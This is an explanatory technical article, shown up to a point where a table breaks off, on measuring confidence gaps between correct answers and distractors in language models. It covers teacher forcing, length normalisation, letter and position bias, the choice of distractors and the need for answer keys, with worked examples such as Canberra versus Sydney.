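# Confidence gaps between correct and wrong answers as early warnings of systematic errors in language models

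## What a confidence gap is and what it is supposed to warn of

A confidence gap measures how much more strongly a language model favours the correct answer to a question than a distractor, a wrong answer chosen because it is plausible. An ordinary test score records only whether the model answered correctly, not the size of this preference. Some researchers hope that a small or negative gap can warn of an error the model has learned before that error causes trouble.

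The capital of Australia is Canberra, but Sydney is larger and more famous. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) open *The Confidence Manifold* with a model that names Sydney as the capital, and ask whether it in some sense knows better. The table below shows the probabilities that four invented models give to the two cities when asked for the capital.

| Invented model | Canberra | Sydney | Marked as | Confidence gap |
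|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | right | +2.89 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.45 | right | +0.06 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | wrong | −0.69 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.90 | wrong | −3.40 |

Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, depends only on which answer the model ranks highest. It gives A and B the same score, although A favours Canberra eighteen to one and B favours it so narrowly that a change of wording might reverse the order. It also gives C and D the same score, although C favours Sydney two to one and D thirty to one. The last column has a different value for each of the four.

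### Reading confidence from a model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software writes by picking one of these tokens, appending it to the text and repeating the calculation. "Confidence" here means how strongly the model favours an answer, as measured by these probabilities. A model can also state its confidence in words ("I am 90% sure"), but that is a separate measure and may not match the probabilities.

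Most answers contain several tokens. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. Such products shrink quickly, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A probability of 1 has a logarithm of 0, a probability of 0.5 has −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has −4.61. Each gap in the table is the difference between two log-probabilities, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities. A gap of +2.89, for example, corresponds to a ratio of 18. The several versions of the formula differ mainly in how they treat answers of unequal length.

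If model D answers freely, it will nearly always write "Sydney", and the transcript won't show how it rates Canberra. With teacher forcing, the researcher can measure this by feeding the model a fixed text, "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and recording the probability it gives each successive token, then doing the same with Sydney. Because the model doesn't generate any text, random sampling doesn't affect the result. In *Confidence Cartography*, Bryan Sanchez uses "teacher-forced confidence" to mean the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of its own training text, and calls them a practical sensor for false beliefs in that text.

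Calibration is the agreement, across a set of answers, between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) describes a well-calibrated model as one that is right about 80% of the time when it expresses 80% confidence. The paper illustrates a failure with a model that names Geoffrey Hinton, with 93% confidence, as the winner of an engineering award that went to Michio Sugeno. One such answer is weak evidence of poor calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated model gets 7 in 100 answers wrong at that confidence, so calibration has to be judged from averages over many answers. On 4,326 short factual questions, the average distance between confidence and accuracy was 0.45 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It fell to 0.037 when the prompt listed the correct answer alongside three distractors, so even a single model's calibration depends on how the question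 is asked.

AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. In a made-up test with three errors and four correct answers, there are twelve pairs of an error and a correct answer. If the score ranks the error as more suspect in nine of them, the AUROC is 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. A confidence signal can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated, because halving every confidence value changes the calibration but not the order.

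The literature also uses "confidence gap" to mean average confidence minus accuracy. Chhikara's paper is about this quantity, despite its title. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) defines a "Confidence–Correctness Gap" in the same way, using the confidence that models state. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) computes an "overconfidence gap" for 22 models on questions with tempting, well-known wrong options. When the models chose a highly popular option, their average confidence was 0.516 and their accuracy 0.027, a difference of 0.489. This kind of gap is calculated over a batch of answers, with no comparison to a distractor. A large positive value is a bad sign, whereas a large positive gap between Canberra and Sydney is a good one.

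### Mistakes, misconceptions and the tests that tell them apart

The idea of learning from *which* wrong answer a person prefers comes from education and is much older than language models. Teachers need to know whether a pupil lacks a piece of knowledge or believes something false, because the remedy differs.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) distinguish mistakes from misconceptions in their study of how people misread a formal logic that engineers use to specify how systems behave over time. A mistake is an error with any cause, such as misunderstanding the question, being tired or ticking the wrong box. A misconception is a wrong idea about the subject. Misconceptions usually show up as mistakes, but most kinds of mistake can occur without a misconception.

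A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test in which each wrong option matches one specific misconception. Greenman and colleagues trace this kind of test to Hestenes's work in physics teaching. If children often take the sign × to mean addition, then a good wrong option for 4 × 3 is 7, because a child who picks it has probably added. Some children would also pick 11 if it were an option, but a teacher could do nothing with that result. The confidence gap also depends on good wrong options. If the question is the capital of Australia, the gap between a model's confidence in Canberra and in Sydney is informative, but the gap between Canberra and Reykjavik almost certainly is not.

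This vocabulary needs somewhat stricter definitions for language models, since tiredness or intentions can't be used to explain a model's errors. A misconception is a stable preference for one wrong answer across wordings and related questions. A model with a misconception about Australia's capital favours Sydney however the question is worded, and probably also places the federal parliament there. Ignorance is the absence of a stable preference among the plausible answers, as when a model answers Sydney under one wording and Melbourne under the next. A systematic error is any error that recurs in the same direction across related questions, wordings or samples.

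Misconceptions cause systematic errors, but so do other things, such as a preference for popular answers. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, 22 models answered questions with popular wrong options. About 29% of their errors were on items that the same model answered correctly when every wrong option was less popular than the correct one. Lack of knowledge alone cannot explain those errors. The models leaned predictably towards famous names, but it would be odd to say that they held a separate false belief about each item.

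Educators found early on that a wrong answer alone is weak evidence of a misconception. In an example from a summary by the environmental-education association NAAEE, a trainee teacher who ticks the option that ozone depletion causes global warming may believe it or may be guessing. Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley (1999) proposed combining multiple-choice answers with a rating of how certain the student is. A wrong answer then suggests a misconception if the student is certain, and missing knowledge if the student is unsure. Three-tier tests also ask for the reason behind the answer. The confidence gap adapts these methods by replacing the certainty rating with token probabilities. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) makes the connection directly by correlating the probabilities that language models give to distractors with the rates at which students choose them.

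Certainty may not identify misconceptions as well as the older tests assumed. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2022) examined survey respondents who claimed to be 100% certain of falsehoods about topics such as climate change and vaccine side effects. Many gave a different response when asked again later. Graham concludes that such answers are best read as "miseducated" guesses, based on mistaken inferences made on the spot, and that surveys generally fail to identify firmly held false beliefs. If that is right for people, then one confident wrong answer from a model should not count as a misconception either, and the definition above needs its requirement of stability.

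A correct answer can also conceal a misconception. *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) describes a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting the smaller number from the larger and attaching a minus sign. This gives −3, which is correct, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is +3. Among 20,964 responses to 15 diagnostic questions, 1.6% combined a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and two of the questions accounted for 71% of these cases. This concentration matters for test design because a model that has learned the wrong rule can still show a healthy positive gap on a badly designed question.

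### The claim in three steps

The case for confidence gaps as early warnings is really a chain of three claims:

1. The gap reflects what the model has learned.
2. A small or negative gap marks a misconception.
3. Such gaps appear before the errors that matter.

Each needs its own evidence, and evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

That the gap reflects something learned is the easiest to believe, since a model's probabilities are a product of its training. But the something may not be knowledge of the fact in question. An answer can score well because it is short or common, or because it fits the phrasing of the prompt. Sanchez, who compared model confidence with the prevalence of false beliefs among people, interprets the result as evidence that confidence tracks how readily a belief spreads through training text, whether or not it is true. On that reading a gap between Canberra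 and Sydney measures which claim circulates more widely. (One of the main correlations behind this interpretation rests on 13 items, so it is a hypothesis with some support and no more.)

Human confidence behaves in a similar way. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, asked 41 students 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions. On the 13 questions where a clear majority chose wrongly, their mean confidence was 69.2%, but only 22.9% of their answers were correct. On those questions they were also more confident when wrong than when right, the reverse of the usual pattern, so their confidence followed the popular answer. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, reports the same reversal across 16 experiments. Neither study involves language models, but a model that learns from human writing could easily pick up the same bias. If so, a confidence gap should be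 best at exposing popular falsehoods, but an obscure truth may also get a poor gap merely because few people write about it.

Inferring a misconception from a small or negative gap is less secure. Model B in the table, with a gap of +0.06, may have learned a half-formed falsehood about Sydney, or it may not know the answer. The 'size' of the probabilities also matters, because 0.60 against 0.30 and 0.02 against 0.01 both give a gap of −0.69, but in the second case most of the probability is on answers outside the comparison. Ignorance also does not always appear as low confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) presented several rival answers to a small model, Qwen3-8B, and asked whether each was correct. The model tended to assign higher confidence to the candidates on questions it had answered wrongly, as if it were open to any suggestion. To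 establish a misconception, a tester has to vary the wording, ask related questions and check several distractors to see whether the model keeps preferring the same wrong answer.

The gap would be a warning only if it appeared before the errors, and this claim about timing needs the most evidence. Someone has to record the gap first, observe the errors afterwards and count the false alarms. A correlation between gaps and errors on the same questions at the same moment does not support the claim. If a model answers by choosing its most probable option, the gap between the correct answer and the strongest distractor is negative exactly when the model is wrong, so an AUROC of 1 follows from the definition and is not evidence of prediction. The errors to be predicted have to occur in free writing, in a later stage of training, in a larger model, or on related questions that nobody tested.

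### The need for an answer key

Calculating the gap requires an answer key, which records the correct answer to each question. A tester who did not know Australia's capital could still measure that model D favours Sydney over Canberra by 3.40, but would not know whether the gap was positive or negative, and so could not tell whether the model was wrong. A mistake in the key reverses the sign of the gap and makes a correct answer look like a misconception.

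Developers can therefore use the gap to audit a model on questions whose answers are already known. They can measure it across a set of such questions, find the topics where a wrong answer gets almost as much confidence as the correct one, and repeat the test on the next version of the model. The gap cannot by itself flag an error on a user's new question, because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer.

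On a new question, the model's confidence in its own reply is still available, but it is a much poorer guide. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the average log-probability per token differed by only about 0.05 between correct and wrong replies, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) shows how much an answer key helps. It separates near misses, which are wrong answers to questions the model gets right in at least three of four orderings of the options, from errors with no such knowledge behind them. The rank of the correct answer among the model's output probabilities, which can't be found without the key, distinguished the two better than the model's confidence in its reply, which reached an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.66. Other signals need no key, including some read from a model's internal activations, but they measure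 something different from the gap and need to be tested separately.

A confidence gap can warn about unseen questions only by extrapolation from questions already tested. If a model favours Sydney over Canberra, Istanbul over Ankara, and Toronto over Ottawa when asked for capitals, a developer has some reason to distrust it on other countries whose capital is not their largest city. The developer would need further testing to learn how far to extend that distrust, because the gaps on the audited questions are not enough to determine it.

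## How to compute the gap

To compute a confidence gap, a tester fixes the prompt, scores the correct answer and each distractor under teacher forcing, adjusts the scores for length if necessary, takes the difference, and combines the results over many questions. Every step involves a choice, and some choices can reverse the sign of the result. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, scored six small Norwegian models under two reasonable setups and got two rankings in largely opposite order.

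### Fixing the prompt

The tester first decides whether to include the candidate answers in the prompt. A cloze prompt contains only the question, and the tester scores the full text of each answer as a continuation. A lettered prompt lists the answers with the labels A, B, C and D, and the tester scores only the letters. A hybrid prompt lists the answers without letters, and the tester scores their full text.

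Lettered prompts make every answer one token long, which avoids the problem of unequal lengths, but they introduce a bias towards particular letters and positions, and small models handle them badly. Qian and colleagues judged each setup by whether its scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. Across models with 2 billion parameters, cloze prompts won 76% of their comparisons with other formats and lettered prompts won 20%. For three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%, so the best format depends on the model.

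The handling of a single space can change a model's measured accuracy. On MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two ways of splitting the text before the answer letter, with the space either attached to the letter or separate. Attaching it raised accuracy for every model and changed which model ranked first. A tester should therefore record the exact prompt, including spaces, and use the same one for every model compared.

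### Scoring and subtracting

The basic score of an answer *a* is its summed log-probability:

L(a) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

Here pⱼ is the probability of the answer's j-th token. Prompt tokens don't count. For models that reason before answering, *LUMOS* (2026) inserts the model's own reasoning between the question and the answer and then applies teacher forcing. This gap depends heavily on which reasoning is inserted, because reasoning that ends by choosing Sydney makes "Sydney" almost certain as the next word. Averaging over several reasoning passages would be sensible.

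Here *c* is the correct answer, *d* is a distractor, n(a) is the number of tokens in answer *a*, and S(a) is either L(a) or L(a)/n(a). The main versions of the gap are as follows.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Summed gap | L(c) − L(d) |
| Per-token gap | L(c)/n(c) − L(d)/n(d) |
| Renormalised probability of *c* | exp L(c) ÷ sum of exp L(a) over all listed options |
| Gap to the strongest distractor | S(c) − largest S(d) |
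| Gap to the average distractor | S(c) − mean of S(d) |

The summed and per-token gaps can have opposite signs, which changes the answer the model appears to favour. The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma, but Dar es Salaam is larger. In an invented example, "Dodoma" is one token with a log-probability of −1.2, and "Dar es Salaam" is four tokens with log-probabilities of −1.5, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. The sums are −1.2 and −2.0, so the summed gap is +0.8. The averages are −1.2 and −0.5, so the per-token gap is −0.7. A tester would conclude from the summed gap that the model knows the capital, but would suspect a misconception from the per-token gap.

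The summed gap is the better description here because it reflects what a user would see. The model is 2.2 times as likely to write "Dodoma" as "Dar es Salaam". Nearly all of the uncertainty in the distractor is in its first token. The tokens after "Dar" are easy to predict, so averaging over them makes the whole answer look more probable than it is. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports the same problem in real models with English verbs. After the early stages of training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher per-token average than their one-token plural forms, so the normalised score no longer measured grammar.

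Normalising for length helps because each extra token can only lower an answer's summed log-probability. If the correct answer is a full sentence and the distractor is a single word, the summed gap will probably be negative whatever the model has learned. When lengths differ only because of phrasing, some correction is needed, but choosing answers of similar length is better.

A tester who normalises for length must also choose the unit. Different models split the same word into different numbers of tokens, so per-token gaps are not strictly comparable between them. For this reason, *TokEval* (2026) divides by the number of bytes in the original text. In English, a byte is usually one character. Dividing by characters in the Tanzanian example gives −0.20 for "Dodoma" and −0.15 for "Dar es Salaam", so the gap is still negative, but small, at about −0.05.

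Experiments have not shown that any one method is clearly best. Qian and colleagues found that dividing by characters was slightly better, winning 55% of comparisons in the small models. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that characters often worked better than tokens on two benchmarks, but not for every training method. On Italian questions with short answers, *Evalita-LLM* (2025) found that dividing by bytes lowered most models' results. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) reports accuracy with and without normalisation, which would be useful in studies of confidence gaps too. Such studies could also count the questions on which the two gaps have opposite signs, because any conclusion based on those questions depends on the choice of formula.

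The renormalised probability is how often the model would pick the correct answer if it had to choose among the listed options. For Dodoma it is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.14), or about 0.68. With only two options, it carries the same information as the summed gap, on a scale from 0 to 1 that is easier to read. Like the gap, it hides how much probability falls outside the list, so a tester should report that too. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that the log-probability of the correct answer rose fairly regularly with the computing power used for training, but that the relation weakened after renormalising because the probabilities of the wrong options fluctuated. Any gap has the same weakness, since it also depends on the wrong answers.

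### Several distractors and many questions

When a question has several distractors, the tester can subtract either the highest distractor score or the average distractor score from the correct answer's score. Suppose the correct answer scores −1.0 and four distractors score −0.5, −6.0, −6.5 and −7.0. The gap to the strongest distractor is −0.5, so the model would answer wrongly. The distractors average −5.0, which gives a gap of +4.0. The average is less sensitive to the choice of any one distractor, but the strongest distractor is better for an early warning because averaging can hide a single high-scoring wrong answer, which is what the test is meant to find.

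The last step is to combine the gaps over many questions, usually by taking their mean or the share that are above zero. Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) report both in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, and their definition is a good example to follow because another researcher could reproduce it. They studied how the language model Qwen3-4B learns new facts from map data using QLoRA, a low-memory training method that leaves a compressed copy of the model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Before training, they wanted to know whether the model already favoured the right answers.

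For each question, the gap was the average log-probability of an answer's tokens minus the average for a distractor. The averages were computed under teacher forcing on the joined prompt and answer, with the prompt masked out. Each question had five distractors, drawn from the correct answers to other questions in the same set and matched on answer type and the relation asked about whenever possible.

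| Questions | Place names | Mean per-token gap | Pairs favouring the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training facts | real | +3.87 | 71.2% |
| Training facts | replaced by codes | +0.26 | 58.5% |
| Reworded facts | real | +4.02 | 69.0% |
| Reworded facts | replaced by codes | +0.84 | 59.3% |

Replacing the names with codes removed most of the gap, as expected if the gap reflected what the model had learned about real places. The table also shows why one summary number is not enough. With real names, the mean gap was larger on the reworded facts than on the training facts, but the share of pairs favouring the correct answer was smaller. A few very large gaps can raise the mean even when a larger share of pairs favours the wrong answer.

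A positive gap also doesn't imply that the model would write the correct answer when responding freely, because five sampled distractors are a small part of everything it could write. With real names, Qwen3-4B favoured the correct answer in 71.2% of pairs on the training facts but wrote exactly that answer only 8.1% of the time.

### When one answer has several wordings

A model may divide its probability for the right answer among several ways of writing it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and gave "computer" and "PC" as an example. If the answer key contains only "computer", any probability on "PC" is not counted, and the gap comes out too small. A distractor's probability can be split in the same way, which makes the gap too large.

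Their remedy compares each answer's probability with the probability it would have without the question. The corrected score is L(a) minus the answer's log-probability after a neutral phrase such as "The answer is". If these neutral log-probabilities are −9.0 for "Dodoma" and −7.0 for "Dar es Salaam", the corrected scores are +7.8 and +5.0, and the summed gap grows from +0.8 to +2.8. The correction raises the rarer name's score more, so it also offsets the advantage of popular answers.

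Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between wordings cannot change which answer wins. This is the case when 1 minus the total probability of the listed answers is smaller than the difference between the two most probable answers, because the runner-up would still lose even if all of that remainder belonged to its other wordings. The Tanzanian example does not meet this condition. Its two answers have a total probability of 0.44, which leaves a remainder of 0.56, far more than the difference of 0.17. The gap of +0.8 might therefore change sign if the tester could count every spelling and paraphrase.

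Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested six models from 2022 or earlier, including versions of GPT-3, on three sets of questions. Listing the options in the prompt moved almost all the probability onto them, particularly when the prompt also contained a solved example. For models trained to follow instructions, two solved examples were enough to rule out any effect of competition on at least 95% of questions. But in one of the older GPT-3 models and in OPT 30B, accuracy on MMLU tended to fall as the listed options gained probability.

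The correction by Holtzman and colleagues raised accuracy whenever the prompt didn't list the options, and generally lowered it in the strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommended a question-only prompt with the correction for models trained only to predict text, and a lettered prompt without it for models trained to follow instructions. These models are now old, but newer results are similar. Qian and colleagues compared how clearly scores stood out from chance with and without the correction. The corrected scores stood out more in 66% of comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters, and in 17% for the larger ones.

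### Bias towards letters and positions

Listing the options creates a different problem, because a model may favour an option for its letter or position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a bias towards a letter, such as "A", which may be more common in text, from a bias towards a position, such as the end of the list. When the experimenters moved the correct answer through all four positions, some models avoided D. The test could not separate the two biases, because D was always last. *GYROval* (2026) describes the cause as still in dispute.

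Accuracy can depend heavily on the position of the correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, and so on, comparing accuracy across positions. When the models answered directly, with no solved examples, accuracy varied by 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. With five solved examples in the prompt, the variation for Qwen3-1.7B grew to 56.9 points. Reasoning before answering reduced the bias for most models in English, but GPT-5.2's accuracy still varied by 20.8 points in Chinese.

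The usual way to correct for letter bias is to show the options in several orders and average the gaps. Suppose that a model prefers Sydney to Canberra by 0.3 in log-probability, and that labeling either city A adds 1.0 to its log-probability. The gap is +0.7 when Canberra is option A and −1.3 when Sydney is. The average is −0.3, which is the model's preference without the letter bias. The bias cancels exactly only if the letter adds the same amount in both orders, which may not be true of real models.

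With four options, four orders are enough to put every option in every position once: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. After each run, the tester must match the letter probabilities to the options they stood for. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, applied this to two small Qwen3 models and 1,200 questions. Under eight different orders, the smaller model changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions and the larger one on 55%. Averaging over four orders raised the smaller model's accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% and the larger one's from 67.4% to 71.2%.

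In one example, a heavily compressed version of the smaller model had to choose which items would be most useful in a power failure. It chose A in all four orders, regardless of which answer was listed there. After averaging, flashlights and extra batteries had a probability of 0.38, against 0.24 for the next option, so the probabilities had contained the right preference.

Averaging doesn't remove all of the effect of answer order. When Khan and colleagues repeated the procedure with the list reversed, the two averages still gave different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. Averaging also takes four times as much computation. PriDe, a method that *SCOPE* (2025) summarises, needs less because it estimates the preference for each letter from 5% of the questions and removes it from the rest. If only the average over a whole test matters, spreading the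 correct answers evenly over the positions may be enough, but a warning about a single question requires averaging that question's results.

### The number of candidates

The gap also depends on how many options the prompt lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families on tasks with 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 candidates, only one of them correct. The tasks included choosing a relevant passage from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, and choosing a diagnosis from MIMIC, a collection of hospital records. Each candidate had a number, and its score was the summed log-probability of that number in a fixed answer template. The gap was the difference between the correct candidate's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong one.

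The gap shrank steadily as the lists grew. The numbered answers were six to eight tokens long, so Lin and colleagues recomputed the gaps on HotpotQA with normalised scores to check whether length caused the shrinkage. The gaps still shrank, and two of the three models ended with negative gaps. The table shows these gaps alongside accuracies from a larger run with 1,000 questions.

| Model | Normalised gap, 5 candidates | Normalised gap, 160 candidates | Accuracy, 5 candidates | Accuracy, 160 candidates |
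|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.97 | 0.80 | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | −0.10 | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.75 | −0.45 | 88.0% | 28.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B had a negative average gap with 160 candidates but still answered most questions correctly. Its gaps were presumably larger in magnitude on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right. With five candidates, Phi-4-mini had a larger gap than Llama-3.1-8B but lower accuracy. So the size of an average gap is a poor basis for comparing models, and even its sign doesn't show whether a model is usually right.

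Some shrinkage is built into the formula, because adding distractors can raise but not lower the strongest distractor's score if all other scores stay the same. But Lin and colleagues found that distractor scores in Llama-3.1-8B changed little while the correct answer's score fell sharply. A check using probabilities instead of log-probabilities also showed a drop for the correct answer, from 0.88 to 0.44 in one model, while the strongest distractor rose from 0.11 to 0.22. Prompt length doesn't explain the whole effect either. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, although it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MIMIC by an average of 6.5 points.

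The model's choices depended partly on where candidates appeared in the list. With 160 candidates on MIMIC, Llama-3.1-8B chose from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time. It still favored early candidates when the experimenters numbered the list backwards, which suggests that position mattered more than the numbers. Shuffling the list several times and choosing among the winners raised this model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 57.5% to 76.5%. However, a repeat with five random seeds, apparently in the same setting, gave only 54.4%, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

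A gap measured with four options is a poor guide to the gap when the same model chooses from a hundred, and gaps from tests with different numbers of options should not be averaged together. Cloze prompts avoid part of the problem because they leave the other candidates out, so adding a distractor cannot change the score of the correct answer.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

Teacher forcing requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't give. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, scored the options by log-probability for open models but had to rely on generated text for closed ones. Lin and colleagues likewise report only accuracy for GPT-5.4. On MIMIC, its accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidates to 49.0% with 640.

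If a provider returns probabilities for only the few most likely next tokens, a lettered prompt may still work. The tester can compute the gap if the letters of both answers are among those tokens. If one letter is missing, its probability is at most the lowest one returned.

A tester who can't see the model's probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. For example, if 100 replies include 30 for Canberra and 60 for Sydney, the estimated gap is log(30/60), or −0.69. The standard error is roughly the square root of 1/30 + 1/60, which is 0.22, so the true gap probably lies between −1.1 and −0.3. The temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, has to be 1 because other values distort the proportions.

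Counting handles competing wordings more directly than teacher forcing, because the tester can group "Dar" with "Dar es Salaam" before counting. But it works badly for rare answers. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.03, about 5% of 100-reply runs will not contain it, and the gap is then undefined. Adding 0.5 to both counts keeps the gap finite but doesn't make it precise, so measuring a strong misconception takes many more samples than measuring a close call. Asking the model to state its confidence takes fewer queries, but those figures would need to be validated separately.

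## Choosing the wrong answers and checking the answer key

The size of a confidence gap depends on which wrong answer the tester chooses. Model C in the opening table gives Canberra a probability of 0.30 and Sydney 0.60. Suppose it also gives Melbourne 0.05 and Reykjavik 0.0001. Its gap is then −0.69 against Sydney, +1.79 against Melbourne and +8.01 against Reykjavik. A tester who reported only the gap against Reykjavik would conclude that the model knows Australia's capital very well. The answer key matters just as much, because a mistake in it reverses the sign of the gap.

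### Four sources of distractors

| Source | What a negative gap suggests | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers of the same type | The model knows very little about the question | Misconceptions, because random answers are rarely tempting |
| Misconceptions written down by experts | A specific, named error | Errors that no expert anticipated |
| Wrong answers that people actually give | A common human error, or a mere preference for popular answers | Errors peculiar to models |
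| Wrong answers written by a model | An answer that models find tempting | Whether the appeal lies in the content or the style |

Random wrong answers are easy to generate, and Zheng and colleagues drew theirs from the correct answers to other questions. But a model can reject easy distractors while knowing little. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, went further and replaced the distractors in four benchmarks with the names of unrelated cities. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 60.2% to 98.6%. A large positive gap against such options shows little more than an ability to recognise the right kind of answer.

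*Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* (Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways experts can write distractors. The quick way is to make a superficial change to the correct answer, such as changing 4/3 to −4/3. The slower way, used in concept inventories, is to apply a common error to the working, such as forgetting to invert the divisor, which turns 1/3 ÷ 1/2 into 1/6. A model's preference for a distractor points to a particular error only if the distractor was written the second way. The options should also have the same form and be mutually exclusive, since a model may otherwise pick up on clues unrelated to the subject.

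Collecting wrong answers from people avoids having to guess which ones would tempt them. Song and Park cite a common guideline that each distractor should attract about 5% of test takers, except on very easy questions. However, collecting enough responses is expensive, and a model may be unlikely to choose a distractor that tempts many pupils.

Models can write any number of distractors, but the results need checking. Zengaffinen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 write three distractors for each of 429 school mathematics problems. When the models reasoned first, their distractors included 52% of those written by experts. Without reasoning, the share was 34% for DeepSeek and 42% for GLM. These figures probably understate the quality of the models' distractors, because one that no expert wrote may still be good.

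A worse problem is that some of the distractors were correct. Without reasoning, DeepSeek offered the correct answer as a distractor an average of 0.39 times per question, compared with 0.02 with reasoning. A confidence gap between two correct answers doesn't help detect errors, so a tester should at least give the model the correct answer before asking for wrong ones. Doing so also improved the match with the experts' distractors by 8%.

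### Strong distractors and the effect of style

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares several sources of distractors within one benchmark. Its 866 questions ask models to answer as a writer from a given time and place between 1831 and 1930 would have. One asks what a theosophical magazine of 1903 would have said about the soul after death. Nearly all the correct answers come from texts of the period, and each question has three to seven distractors. For open models, the paper compares the answers' per-token log-probabilities under teacher forcing. The table shows how often each kind of distractor beat the correct answer on the 346 questions that allow the most room for judgement.

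| Distractor | Beat the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Marked in advance as partly valid | 64% |
| Other model-written answer | 55% |
| Written by hand | 39% |
| Taken from another historical source | 37% |
| Taken from the same book | 28% |
| Spoken by the same character | 23% |
| Negation of the correct answer | 17% |

Human editors marked the strongest distractors before any model took the test, and models preferred these almost two-thirds of the time. People can therefore predict fairly well which wrong answers a model will prefer. But the editors marked these distractors because they were partly valid, and gave them half credit. Preferring a half-right answer is not clearly an error, so these items are poor evidence of misconceptions.

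Style also explains some of the losses. Models wrote most of the strongest distractors, in modern prose, and most of the models tested had learned mainly from modern text. The distractors that best matched the style of the correct answer, such as negations and passages from the same book, beat it least often. Qwen 2.5 72B favoured the correct answer on only 10.8% of the fill-in-the-gap questions, compared with 39.5% for Talkie, a much smaller model trained only on texts up to about 1930. When the models wrote their own answers, the instruction-tuned Qwen scored 19.1% and the two versions of Talkie 1.5% and 6.3%. Qwen's weak result under teacher forcing therefore reflects its preference for modern phrasing more than its ability to answer.

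Some distractors differ from the correct answer only in style. A mechanics question from 1895 has the answer "13.36 lbs", and one of its distractors is "13.4 lbf", which is the same force after rounding. Comparing the two is reasonable when testing period language, but it would be useless when looking for misconceptions about mechanics. To find misconceptions, the tester should write the correct answer and the distractors in the same style.

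### Beating one wrong answer among many

Even with good distractors, a model can give the correct answer more probability than any single wrong answer and still give most of its probability to wrong answers. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) demonstrates this with small models trained from scratch on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The main training texts contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the "random" version, every wrong solution contained its own random error. In the "coherent" version, all wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed one false rule.

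Krestnikov measured the models' preferences in two ways. Pair accuracy is the share of problems on which the correct solution has a higher average log-probability per token than one wrong solution. In other words, it is the share of positive per-token gaps. The second measure compares the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrong_N)]

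When the list of wrong answers is complete, the renormalised probability is the correct solution's share of the total probability. This share and the confidence gap can disagree widely. Suppose a model has no preference for truth and reproduces the frequencies in its training text, giving half of its probability to the correct solution and splitting the other half evenly among N wrong ones. Each wrong solution gets 0.5/N, so the gap against each is log N, which is +0.69 for two wrong solutions and +2.30 for ten. The correct solution is more probable than each wrong one in both cases, but its share is still one half.

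Krestnikov then varied the number of false rules. Half of the training solutions were wrong, and each wrong one applied a false rule chosen at random. The models had 3.5 million parameters, and the results are averages over four training runs.

| Number of false rules | Pair accuracy | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|---|
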